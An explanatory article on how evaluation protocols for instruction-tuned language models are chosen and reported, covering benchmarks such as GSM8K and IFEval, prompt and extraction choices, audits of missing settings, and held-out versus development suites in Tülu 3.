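# Evaluation protocols in instruction-tuning research: how to choose, report and check them

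## What an evaluation protocol contains

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on instructions paired with desired answers, so that the model does what a prompt asks. The base model is the model before this training. Researchers mostly report the success of instruction tuning as scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions with a way of marking the answers. An evaluation protocol consists of the choices made in getting from a benchmark to a score: which questions to use, how to word the prompt, how the model generates its text, how to mark that text, and how to average the marks.

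*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first large demonstrations of instruction tuning. The Google team rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

The training changes what a model does with a request. A base model has learned to predict the next word of text, most of it from the internet, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking for an explanation of the Moon landing for a six-year-old. GPT-3, a base model, might set off into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of it, began its answer "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The research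 paper on InstructGPT has a starker case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked both models, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as if the page were a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote about the frog. (They picked the prompts to make the point, though not the outputs.)

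Some of this difference comes from drawing out abilities the model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as a way to "unlock" such abilities in GPT-3, using less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. A good prompt can also draw out some of them, which complicates measurement. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples before the request, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. In comparisons of the largest models by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. About 14 points of the apparent benefit of tuning therefore depended on how the researchers prompted GPT-3.

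### From one question to one score

The whole chain is easiest to see on a single question. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems written by people. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? The dataset's own solution, as shown in the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

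An evaluation protocol first specifies which questions to score. GSM8K has two parts, or splits, with 7,473 questions for training and 1,319 for testing, according to *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025). Janet's question is in the test split. The test split serves as held-out data, meaning tasks or examples that developers keep out of training and out of every decision they make while building the model. A team that runs the test questions every week and keeps whatever change helps has used them to build the model, even if the model never trained on them. A careful team therefore separates its development suite, the benchmarks that guide such decisions, from an unseen suite, which it runs only on the finished model. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident, word for word or as close copies. This is called contamination, and it is a constant concern for public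 datasets like GSM8K.

Not every paper uses the full test split. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports results on "a randomly sampled subset of 1000 questions" from GSM8K. This phrase doesn't specify which questions were sampled or which split they came from.

A protocol also specifies the prompt. Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its *GSM8K* evaluation by default puts ten solved examples, picked with a fixed random seed, before Janet's question. The instructions ask for step-by-step work and a last line with "ANSWER:" and the number. EvalScope's template also asks for step-by-step reasoning, but with the number inside a box command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The score depends heavily on whether the model has room for working. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter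 model to output the answer with no steps before it, the score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Before a chat model receives that prompt, the software has to wrap Janet's question in a chat template, a set of special tokens and role markers that indicate where the user's turn starts and where the model's own turn begins. These must match the markers in the text the model was tuned on, which can differ even between models that share a base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, gives Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B as an example and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Without the final marker, which opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of solving the problem. The experiment on 1,000 questions in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* used no chat template,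 which is a legitimate choice but makes it a different test.

The evaluator must also choose the settings under which the model generates its answer. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word; at zero, the model always takes the most likely one. The maximum output length is the point where the software cuts the text off, possibly before Janet's total appears. The number of samples is how many attempts the model gets. For their basic score, Cobbe and colleagues took one solution per question at temperature 0. For another, they allowed 100 attempts per question at temperature 0.7 and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Both scores are solve rates on GSM8K. The researchers also gave their models a calculator, which replaced the model's own arithmetic wherever the model called it. The prompts in Inspect Evals and EvalScope do not provide one.

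Answer extraction is the step in which a program applies a rule to find the final answer in a model's output. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the output ends, "So she makes $18 a day, from 9 eggs at $2." The code of XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, contains two such rules. The strict rule accepts only a number that follows four hash marks, which is how GSM8K's reference solutions end, so it returns nothing. The flexible rule takes the last number in the text, so it returns 2. Both rules mark the model wrong on a problem it solved. Some papers run both kinds of rule. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, runs them on a named variant of GSM8K with, in the paper's words, "superior parsing rules".

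The last step is to compare the extracted answer with the reference answer, 18. The usual criterion is exact match, which needs a rule for whether "18.00" matches "18", since they are the same number written as different strings. Janet's question scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The accuracy in the paper's results table is the average score over all 1,319 test questions, so this one question changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A faulty extraction rule can distort the accuracy far more, because it applies to every question.

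Most researchers use an evaluation harness, which is software that runs benchmarks on models with fixed prompts and scoring code. A paper that gives the harness, its version and its settings has therefore given most of the protocol. Instance-level outputs are the record of each prompt, answer and score behind the average. Readers need this record to discover that Janet's 18 turned into a 2, because the average alone doesn't show it.

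Multiple-choice benchmarks can use likelihood scoring, which doesn't require the model to generate text. The software looks up the probability that the model gives to each answer option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This removes the need to search a response for the answer, but it adds a decision about how to present the options, which can have large effects, as the end of this section describes.

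### Three kinds of evaluation

Unlike Janet's question, many of the things people ask a tuned model have no single right answer, so instruction-tuning research uses three kinds of evaluation.

Researchers began measuring accuracy on held-out tasks to study whether training on many tasks helps a model with new ones. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets into twelve clusters by task type and tested each cluster on a model that had not trained on any dataset in it. Some earlier work had withheld only the dataset being tested. On this measure, with zero-shot prompts, their tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

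Checkable instructions are requests such as "answer in under 50 words", where a short program can determine whether the model complied. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval from 541 prompts with 25 types of these instructions, because human grading was slow and expensive and grading by another model was open to bias. A later benchmark, IFBench, widens the range of constraints, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). The programs that check these instructions test only whether a response meets the constraint. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words, and a response with the wrong name would still pass if it kept to the limit.

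The third kind of measure is preference between open-ended answers. Ouyang and colleagues made it their main measure in 2022, using paid labelers to judge outputs on real prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval later replaced the labelers with a model judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers.

A single paper may use more than one protocol. In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested models on exam questions, reading comprehension and programming. They also gave the models 200 writing prompts and had ChatGPT grade each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence.

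Protocols should combine different kinds of evaluation because they can give conflicting results for the same training. Ouyang and colleagues tuned a copy of GPT-3 on the data that had produced strong results on held-out tasks for Wei and colleagues. On customers' prompts, the copy won about 30% of comparisons against a baseline trained on human-written demonstrations, while InstructGPT won 73% against the same baseline. Conversely, training on human preferences at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and mixing some of the original training back in recovered only part of the loss. I don't think either result shows that one kind of evaluation is the right one.

 

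### Reproducing a score and comparing scores

Researchers reproduce a score by running the same protocol on the same model and getting the same number, which checks the report. They can also run the protocol on different models and compare the scores to rank the models. Either is possible without the other.

*JudgeArena* (2026) presents software for evaluation with model judges. Anyone can rerun its evaluations from the metadata supplied with them, but the scores are not directly comparable with the published leaderboards because the judge and its scoring method differ. On MT-Bench the opponent also differs, since JudgeArena compares models against answers from GPT-4 and the official default is GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is just as common to be able to compare models without being able to reproduce their published scores. A researcher who cannot recover the protocol behind two scores can still rank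 the models fairly by running both under a new protocol, given access to them.

Scores from two papers are comparable only if their protocols match, and using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee that. IFEval has public code and fixed prompts, but it yields four scores for one set of outputs. Accuracy can be calculated over single instructions or over whole prompts, where a prompt counts as correct only if every instruction in it is followed. Each of these can be checked strictly, or loosely enough to allow stray formatting marks and an opening line such as "Sure, here it is". Zhou and colleagues report scores from 76.9% to 85.4% for GPT-4 and from 43.1% to 59.1% for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model.

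The gaps can be wider with likelihood scoring. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected scores that different sources had published for the same base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Two of those sources, a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and Meta's Llama 3 documentation, used 25 solved examples. The leaderboard's software scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the list of options, whereas Meta's protocol showed the options with letters and scored the letter.

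| Model | Accuracy, options scored separately (leaderboard) | Accuracy, lettered options (Llama 3 documentation) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | 78.6 |

Changing the protocol changes the weakest model's score by less than a point and the strongest model's by more than 18 points, so no fixed correction converts one column into the other. Both columns put Llama 3 8B ahead of Llama 2 13B, but a reader who compared the leaderboard's score for Llama 3 8B (60.2) with Meta's score for Llama 2 13B (67.6) would conclude the opposite.

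## How much goes unreported, and why

Gu and colleagues could trace the gaps between the ARC-Challenge scores to the answer format because they knew both protocols, but often a reader can't find the protocol. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to choose between two published scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and learned that the two teams had run the model inside different software, and that the official version of this software had changed in the meantime, but they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

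Several groups have tried to count how often papers and leaderboards leave out details of their evaluation protocols. The share with something missing ranges from about 9% to about 99%, mostly because the groups looked for different things in different places.

### Counts from databases of results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from harness logs, leaderboards and community contributions, and sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each combination, they checked whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum output length. Where the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, they also looked for the harness and for the plan and limits of the run. At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing from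 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

Changing the maximum answer length can reverse a finding about instruction tuning. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports GSM8K scores for base and tuned models under two limits, with the same prompt, answer extraction and other settings. With at most 192 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) per answer, tuning seemed to raise accuracy by about 12 points. With 768 tokens, which gave the base model room to finish, tuning lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 58 points, from 78.0% to the low twenties, and that of a 9-billion-parameter model by about 10 points. A reader given only the first result, without the limit, could not detect the problem.

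Developers reported less about their evaluations than outside evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%. Some of this gap may exist because outside evaluators supply more harness logs, which include the settings, whereas numbers taken from launch posts or technical reports come without them. A second report that could fill the gaps is rare, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

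Reuel and colleagues took their data on individual runs from the shared database that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present in *Every Eval Ever*, so the two groups' audits aren't independent. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field in their records is filled in. The model's name always is, the link to the benchmark's source is 96% of the time, and the metric's identifier is 77% of the time. The inference platform (the service that ran the model) is filled in 27% of the time, and temperature and maximum output length are each filled in 23% of the time.

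These rates are averages over 31 source formats, each with equal weight, so a small project with careful logs counts as much as a huge leaderboard. Counted row by row, the platform is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of cases. The 27% average describes how often a typical format records the platform, while the 2% of rows that record it is closer to what someone would find by picking results at random. Equal weighting probably also explains much of the difference between the 23% for temperature here and the 6% in Reuel and colleagues' count.

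### Counts from papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education, coding, scientific reasoning and other applied areas. A language model extracted details from every abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable copy. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation, which matters because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of 524 full texts about such models, 21.2% stated whether this mode was on.

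Gringras and Salahshoor could determine which settings applied in 3,052 full texts. Only 36 of those papers (1.18%) disclosed all the applicable settings. The share rose from 0.60% for papers from 2023 to 3.00% for papers from 2026.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) is an older audit of 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late 2022 and October 2023. About 91% gave their prompts, 53% linked to a repository with usable code or data, and 50% did both. Only 29% gave the model version, even though Balloccu and colleagues generally accepted experiment dates instead when a paper used the ChatGPT website. Peer-reviewed papers and preprints provided both prompts and a usable repository at similar rates (48% and 51%), but peer-reviewed papers gave the model version more often (40% against 23%).

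Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, say that most studies, including AI companies' technical reports, don't release the scripts that extract answers from the models' text. They give examples but no count. The problem predates chat models. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), an audit of papers on text generation, found that 3 of 66 papers released an evaluation suite or analysis script and 2 of 65 released their systems' outputs on the test set.

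Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the software around the model, the generation settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks, including GSM8K, averaged 0.66. Only two of the twelve got full marks for generation settings. A single auditor scored every paper once, and some scores were borderline. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for the software around the model, but it tested models with a plain prompt, so a second auditor might reasonably have judged that field inapplicable.

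### Why 91% and 96.5% don't conflict

Balloccu and colleagues found prompts in 91% of papers, and Reuel and colleagues found a basic field missing from 96.5% of combinations. A paper that prints its whole prompt but omits the maximum output length would pass the first audit and fail the second.

The table below arranges the results by field and includes two further sets of papers. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) covers papers that use language models on software-engineering tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers from highly ranked journals.

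| Field | Share reporting it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91% | 212 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Balloccu and colleagues) |
| Exact prompt | 49.1% | 159 medical papers (Ko and colleagues) |
| Model version | 96.9% | 159 medical papers (Ko and colleagues) |
| Model version | 29% | 212 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Balloccu and colleagues) |
| Exact model version | 16.4% | Software-engineering papers (*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*) |
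| Date of evaluation | 50.9% | 159 medical papers (Ko and colleagues) |
| Date of evaluation | 18.4% | 4,757 full texts in applied fields (Gringras and Salahshoor) |
| Temperature | 23% | 31 source formats, equally weighted (Batzner and colleagues) |
| Temperature | 6.1% | 50,461 combinations (Reuel and colleagues) |
| Maximum output length | 4.4% | 50,461 combinations (Reuel and colleagues) |

The figures for the model version range from 16% to 97%, so they also depend heavily on which papers an audit covers and how strictly it defines the version. For example, one auditor might accept "GPT-4", while another might require the dated release.

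How much seems unreported also depends on where the auditor looks. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) has an appendix with many of the details that databases lack. All the models were evaluated with the same chat template, which was also the one used in training. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the prompt contained no solved examples. For a coding benchmark, the temperature was 0.8, and a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. A program that copied only the paper's results table into a database would record that temperature as missing.

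Gringras and Salahshoor's results give some idea of how large this effect can be. They found the reasoning mode in 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts, though the two figures come from different sets of papers. The 96.5% therefore describes how often settings are missing from the collected record of a score. It overestimates how often they were never published anywhere, and nobody has measured by how much. The test behind the figure is also too lenient, because an ordinary, non-agent result passes with only a temperature and a maximum length, even if the random seed and the rule for extracting answers are unknown.

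### What can be inferred about instruction tuning

These audits all cover language-model evaluation in general. There doesn't seem to be a count for instruction-tuning papers alone. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) surveys instruction-tuned models, but it rates them on 13 features, such as open code, open training data and the existence of a paper, none of which concerns the evaluation protocol.

The closest available count of evaluation reporting covers fine-tuned models in general, including those trained to rank documents or filter unsafe text. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) examined model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They sampled the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models and another 200 drawn at random from the rest of the top 5,000. In the random sample, 73% of the cards report evaluation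 scores, but only 1.5% report results from more than one training run. Among the most downloaded models, 49% of the cards report scores and none reports more than one run. Readers of nearly all these cards can't tell how much the score would change if the model were retrained.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the protocol behind the published scores of one instruction-tuned model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct. Its developers publish their evaluation code as well as a technical report, which made it a favourable case. Even so, Dhar and colleagues often had to consult other papers and benchmark websites to find out which metric a score used. They eventually found a metric and a prompting condition for all nine capability benchmarks. For GSM8K, for example, the prompt included eight solved examples with step-by-step reasoning. For safety, the developers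 reported only one average over six datasets.

Instruction-tuning papers probably often omit generation settings too, because they use many of the same benchmarks and harnesses as the work in the audits. But none of the percentages can be applied to them, because the databases overrepresent the most capable models, Gringras and Salahshoor studied applied research, and Balloccu and colleagues studied two closed models. Researchers who tune a model themselves know which version they tested, so they should find the version easier to report. The chat template matters more for tuned models than for base models, but none of the figures above shows how often papers report it.

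### Proposed causes

Much less is known about why researchers leave these details out. Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays, cost and limited access to models as possible reasons for their findings, but say they tested none of them. For most proposed causes, there is some evidence that the practice exists, but no estimate of how many omissions it accounts for.

Defaults inherited from software leave the clearest traces. About half the cards in Choi and colleagues' random sample use a template that Hugging Face's training software fills in automatically with the training settings, the random seed and the score of one run. Of the 110 cards in that sample that list a fixed seed, 92 give 42, the software's default. Developers evidently publish what the software fills in, including settings that many of them probably never considered. The survey covers only training settings, but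 evaluation harnesses also have defaults, and I infer that someone who never sets a maximum output length may not realise that there is one. At least one inherited evaluation setting is known to have affected results. The 192-token limit that made tuning look helpful on GSM8K came from the project's original selection pipeline.

Even a careful paper can leave gaps if it copies a baseline score from a rival model's paper, because it can give the settings only if that paper did. Balloccu and colleagues advise against copying and recommend rerunning all the systems on the same data, but they don't count how many papers copy. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, whose published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 differ because of the harnesses used. A paper that copied either score without naming the harness would leave its readers unsure how the model was tested.

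Protocols also change during development. Of the papers covered in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, 46.5% mention refining their prompts. It's hard to believe that the teams behind the other 53.5% all kept the first wording they tried, but the count doesn't distinguish teams that revised their prompts without reporting it from teams that never revised them. It also doesn't show whether the changes caused the poor records, for instance because a team no longer knew which version had produced which score.

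Evaluation is expensive. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a full run of a large agent benchmark costs thousands of dollars per model, and believe this is usually why papers test on part of a benchmark without saying so. Many of the papers in Balloccu and colleagues' audit gave cost as the reason for using the free ChatGPT website, where users can't set the temperature. Cost can therefore explain small samples, single runs and copied baselines, but not why someone who chose a temperature didn't report it.

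For the same reason, page limits are a weak explanation for missing details. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the three most important items on their proposed checklist, including the exact model version and reasoning mode, would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. The rest can go in an appendix. Limited space may affect where details appear more than whether they are reported. Balloccu and colleagues found that papers often state the size of the whole dataset prominently but put the much smaller number of questions they used in a footnote, an appendix or the limitations section.

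Commercial secrecy may explain only some of the missing details. It could account for the difference between developers' reports and outsiders' reports, and for another of Dhar and colleagues' cases, Google's closed model Gemini Flash 2.0, for which they couldn't establish the metric behind any of 13 benchmark scores. But they also couldn't find the metric for 6 of 11 scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, which anyone can download. Academic authors with no product to protect leave out settings too, and a setting such as temperature is unlikely to be a trade secret. Secrecy may matter more for the test questions and prompts that companies use internally, which these audits don't measure.

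Developers plausibly have an incentive to report their best number, but its effect is hard to observe because the evidence would lie in unpublished runs. Choi and colleagues found two model cards that describe the released model as the best of three seeds, and one that mentions a discarded run with a different learning rate, which had collapsed to chance level. These disclosures show that some developers select among runs, but not how many others do so without reporting it. Laskar and colleagues warn, without presenting a case, that researchers who don't explain how they chose the generation settings may have tuned them on the test questions.

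Some conferences try to prevent omissions with a checklist that authors fill in themselves. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) prints one, which includes a question on whether the paper specifies "all the training and test details" needed to understand the results. Its authors answer yes and list the tested models, seeds, batch sizes and several other items. They answer no to the next question, on error bars, so they didn't just answer yes to everything. The question on details gives data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimizer as examples, but not the chat template or the maximum output length, so authors could honestly answer yes without having thought of either. No one appears to have checked a large set of such answers against the papers, so we don't know whether authors answer yes without looking, as some suspect.

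Medicine provides some indirect evidence on whether reporting rules help, because it has more of them than the other fields in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample. In medicine, 28% of the full texts give the evaluation date, compared with 5% in coding. But only 1.28% of medical papers disclose every applicable setting, compared with 2.42% in coding. Although the two fields differ in many other ways, one would expect this pattern if authors reported the items on a checklist and overlooked the others. The checklist that Ko and colleagues applied to medical papers includes the date.

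## Deciding what to hold out, and saying so

The conference checklist described above lists data splits among the details authors should report. Authors could answer yes because they report results on held-out data, but "held-out" has at least four meanings in instruction-tuning research.

"Held out" can mean that the evaluation uses new examples of a task the model trained on. A model tuned on GSM8K's training questions hasn't seen the test questions, but it has trained on thousands of problems from the same source. The term can also mean a new task of a familiar type, such as a mathematics dataset that other people wrote, or a new type of task, such as translation for a model that never trained on translation. Finally, it can mean that the developers never consulted the benchmark's scores while choosing data, settings or checkpoints (the copies of a model saved during training). Developers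 can use a benchmark's scores to make all of those choices even if it contains a wholly new type of task.

Confusingly, researchers also use "zero-shot" in two senses: for a prompt without solved examples and for a task without training examples. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of instruction-tuned models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its IFEval prompts contain no solved examples, so the test is zero-shot in the first sense. But the team had trained the models on about 30,000 synthetic instructions covering all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, and it used IFEval scores to help pick the final 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how far five benchmarks are held out for that model. HumanEval is a coding benchmark, and IFEval-OOD is a variant of IFEval with 52 other constraints.

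| Benchmark | New examples | New dataset or constraints | New type of task | Not consulted in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | No | No | No |
| IFEval | Yes | No | No | No |
| HumanEval | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IFEval-OOD | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the five is a new type of task, because the team collected or wrote training data for each of these skills.

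### How the early papers drew the line

The first large studies of instruction tuning held out whole types of task. Wei and colleagues withheld each cluster of datasets in turn and tuned a separate model each time, so the name FLAN refers to several models. They also dropped closely related datasets from training. For example, when they tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they left out the paraphrase datasets too.

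"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" kept each type of task it tested out of FLAN's training, but was less strict about development data when comparing FLAN with GPT-3. It reported that FLAN did better on 20 of 25 datasets, using the instruction wording that had scored best on a development set for each one. Labelled examples of the held-out task had therefore helped to choose the prompt.

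Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, kept four types of task out of training: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, telling apart the senses of a word, and completing a sentence. They chose the checkpoint by its validation scores on the training tasks and reported the median score across all prompt wordings. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters.

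The boundaries between task types are partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues had a cluster for commonsense reasoning, but Sanh and colleagues left it out because the datasets under that label cover anything from innate knowledge to graduate-level theorems. They mostly grouped datasets by format. The same dataset can therefore belong to a new task type in one paper and a trained one in another.

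Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, had far more material, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. They held out 12 types, containing 154 tasks, of which 119 were in English. They also excluded any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, because a model could otherwise train on the test passages with different questions. This left 757 training tasks for the English test. Their standard prompt contained a task definition and two solved examples, so they tested new task types with few-shot prompts, whereas Lambert and colleagues tested constraints seen in training with a zero-shot prompt.

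Later training mixtures made these divisions less clear, starting with T0's own variants. Sanh and colleagues released T0+, which they trained on GPT-3's evaluation datasets as well, and T0++, which added most of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. T0++ was therefore trained to tell apart the senses of a word, a type of task held out of T0's training. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 instructions that aren't divided into tasks. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) put it in a separate group of models, whose developers test them on unseen instructions rather than unseen tasks.

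Tülu 3's supervised training data has 939,344 prompts, including nearly 90,000 from a successor to FLAN's own collection. With a mixture like this, it is hard to say what would count as a new type of task. Starting from a base model doesn't solve this problem. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of several recent base models, including Qwen and OLMo 1.7, put instruction data into the original training. Developers who keep records can at least say exactly whether they consulted a benchmark.

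### Tülu 3's development and unseen suites

Lambert and colleagues split their evaluation into a development suite and an unseen suite. They consulted the development suite, which includes MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and HumanEval, throughout the project. The unseen suite covers the same skills apart from safety, and they didn't look at its scores while developing the models. They used older models to settle its prompts and extraction rules.

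They used the development suite to choose the training data, the random seed and the checkpoint. They ran the supervised stage of the 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds, which gave average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when a program confirmed that its answer was right. They evaluated the smaller model every 100 steps during this stage and chose the checkpoint with the best overall performance on IFEval and MATH, a set of competition problems.

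Selection like this raises the reported score, even when the candidates are equally good. Suppose ten checkpoints differ on IFEval only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of them will on average score about 2.3 points above the mean, and none of that advantage will carry over to a new benchmark. If the team had selected on the unseen suite, it would have had no scores left that were unaffected by selection.

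The next table compares the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised training with the final version.

| Skill | Development benchmark | Score | Unseen benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 → 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBench Hard | 67.9 → 66.0 | AGIEval English | 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 → 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 → 35.4 |
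| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench, hard subset | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 72.8 → 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 → 24.3 |
| Average | | 64.9 → 68.8 | | 29.9 → 32.4 |

The constraints in IFEval-OOD may simply be harder than those in IFEval, so the gap between 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD doesn't measure overfitting. The changes in score are more informative. The average rose by 3.9 points on the development benchmarks and 2.5 on the unseen ones, so much of the progress carried over. Less of it did in mathematics, where MATH rose by 12.2 points and DeepMind Mathematics by 3.1. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting explains the difference. MATH often requires LaTeX, and their models tended to use it on DeepMind Mathematics too, where it interfered with the working and broke the extraction of answers. The fall on BigCodeBench amounts to about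 six of its 148 problems, so I wouldn't read much into it.

Their experiments with the training data show that only some development gains carried over to held-out tests. When they left out the mathematics data, MATH fell by 8.0 points and the held-out DeepMind Mathematics by 9.0, so what the model learned from those data transferred fully. When they left out the synthetic data that included the IFEval-style instructions, IFEval fell by 19.2 points, from 72.8 to 53.6, while IFEval-OOD barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. Those data had raised the development score without improving performance on new constraints, which a team with only a development suite would have missed.

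The two suites also rank models differently. Llama 3.1 Instruct is Meta's own tuned version of the base models that Lambert and colleagues used.

| Model | Development average | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.9 | 36.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 | 51.3 |

Tülu 3 leads at both sizes on the development suite, even without the safety benchmarks, and trails at both sizes on the unseen suite. Its developers may have made decisions that suited their development benchmarks. Alternatively, Meta may have used some of the "unseen" benchmarks to develop Llama, since they were held out only from Tülu 3's development. Lambert and colleagues say they can't determine whether this happened. More broadly, they warn that they can't rule out that companies with closed models such as GPT-4o mini trained on their benchmarks,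 so they can't clearly judge any model without public tuning data.

### Do gains on IFEval carry over to new constraints?

Several of the Tülu 3 researchers and others studied the IFEval problem further in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). They built IFBench from 58 constraints that IFEval lacks, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 previously unreleased prompts from real users. The final Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench.

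Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Low scores on IFBench don't establish this alone, because they deliberately included challenging constraints, and even a model with no exposure to IFEval might score lower on IFBench. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained the same model on the same prompts by two methods. Reinforcement learning reached 89.7 on IFEval, ten points more than a method based on pairs of better and worse answers. On IFBench it scored 30.6 and the other method 29.3, so nearly all of its advantage was specific to IFEval.

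In another experiment, they trained on 29 new constraints that appear in neither benchmark and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number added had less effect on IFBench. They also changed the numbers within familiar constraints. For "at most N sentences", they drew N from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained on separate ranges like these consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

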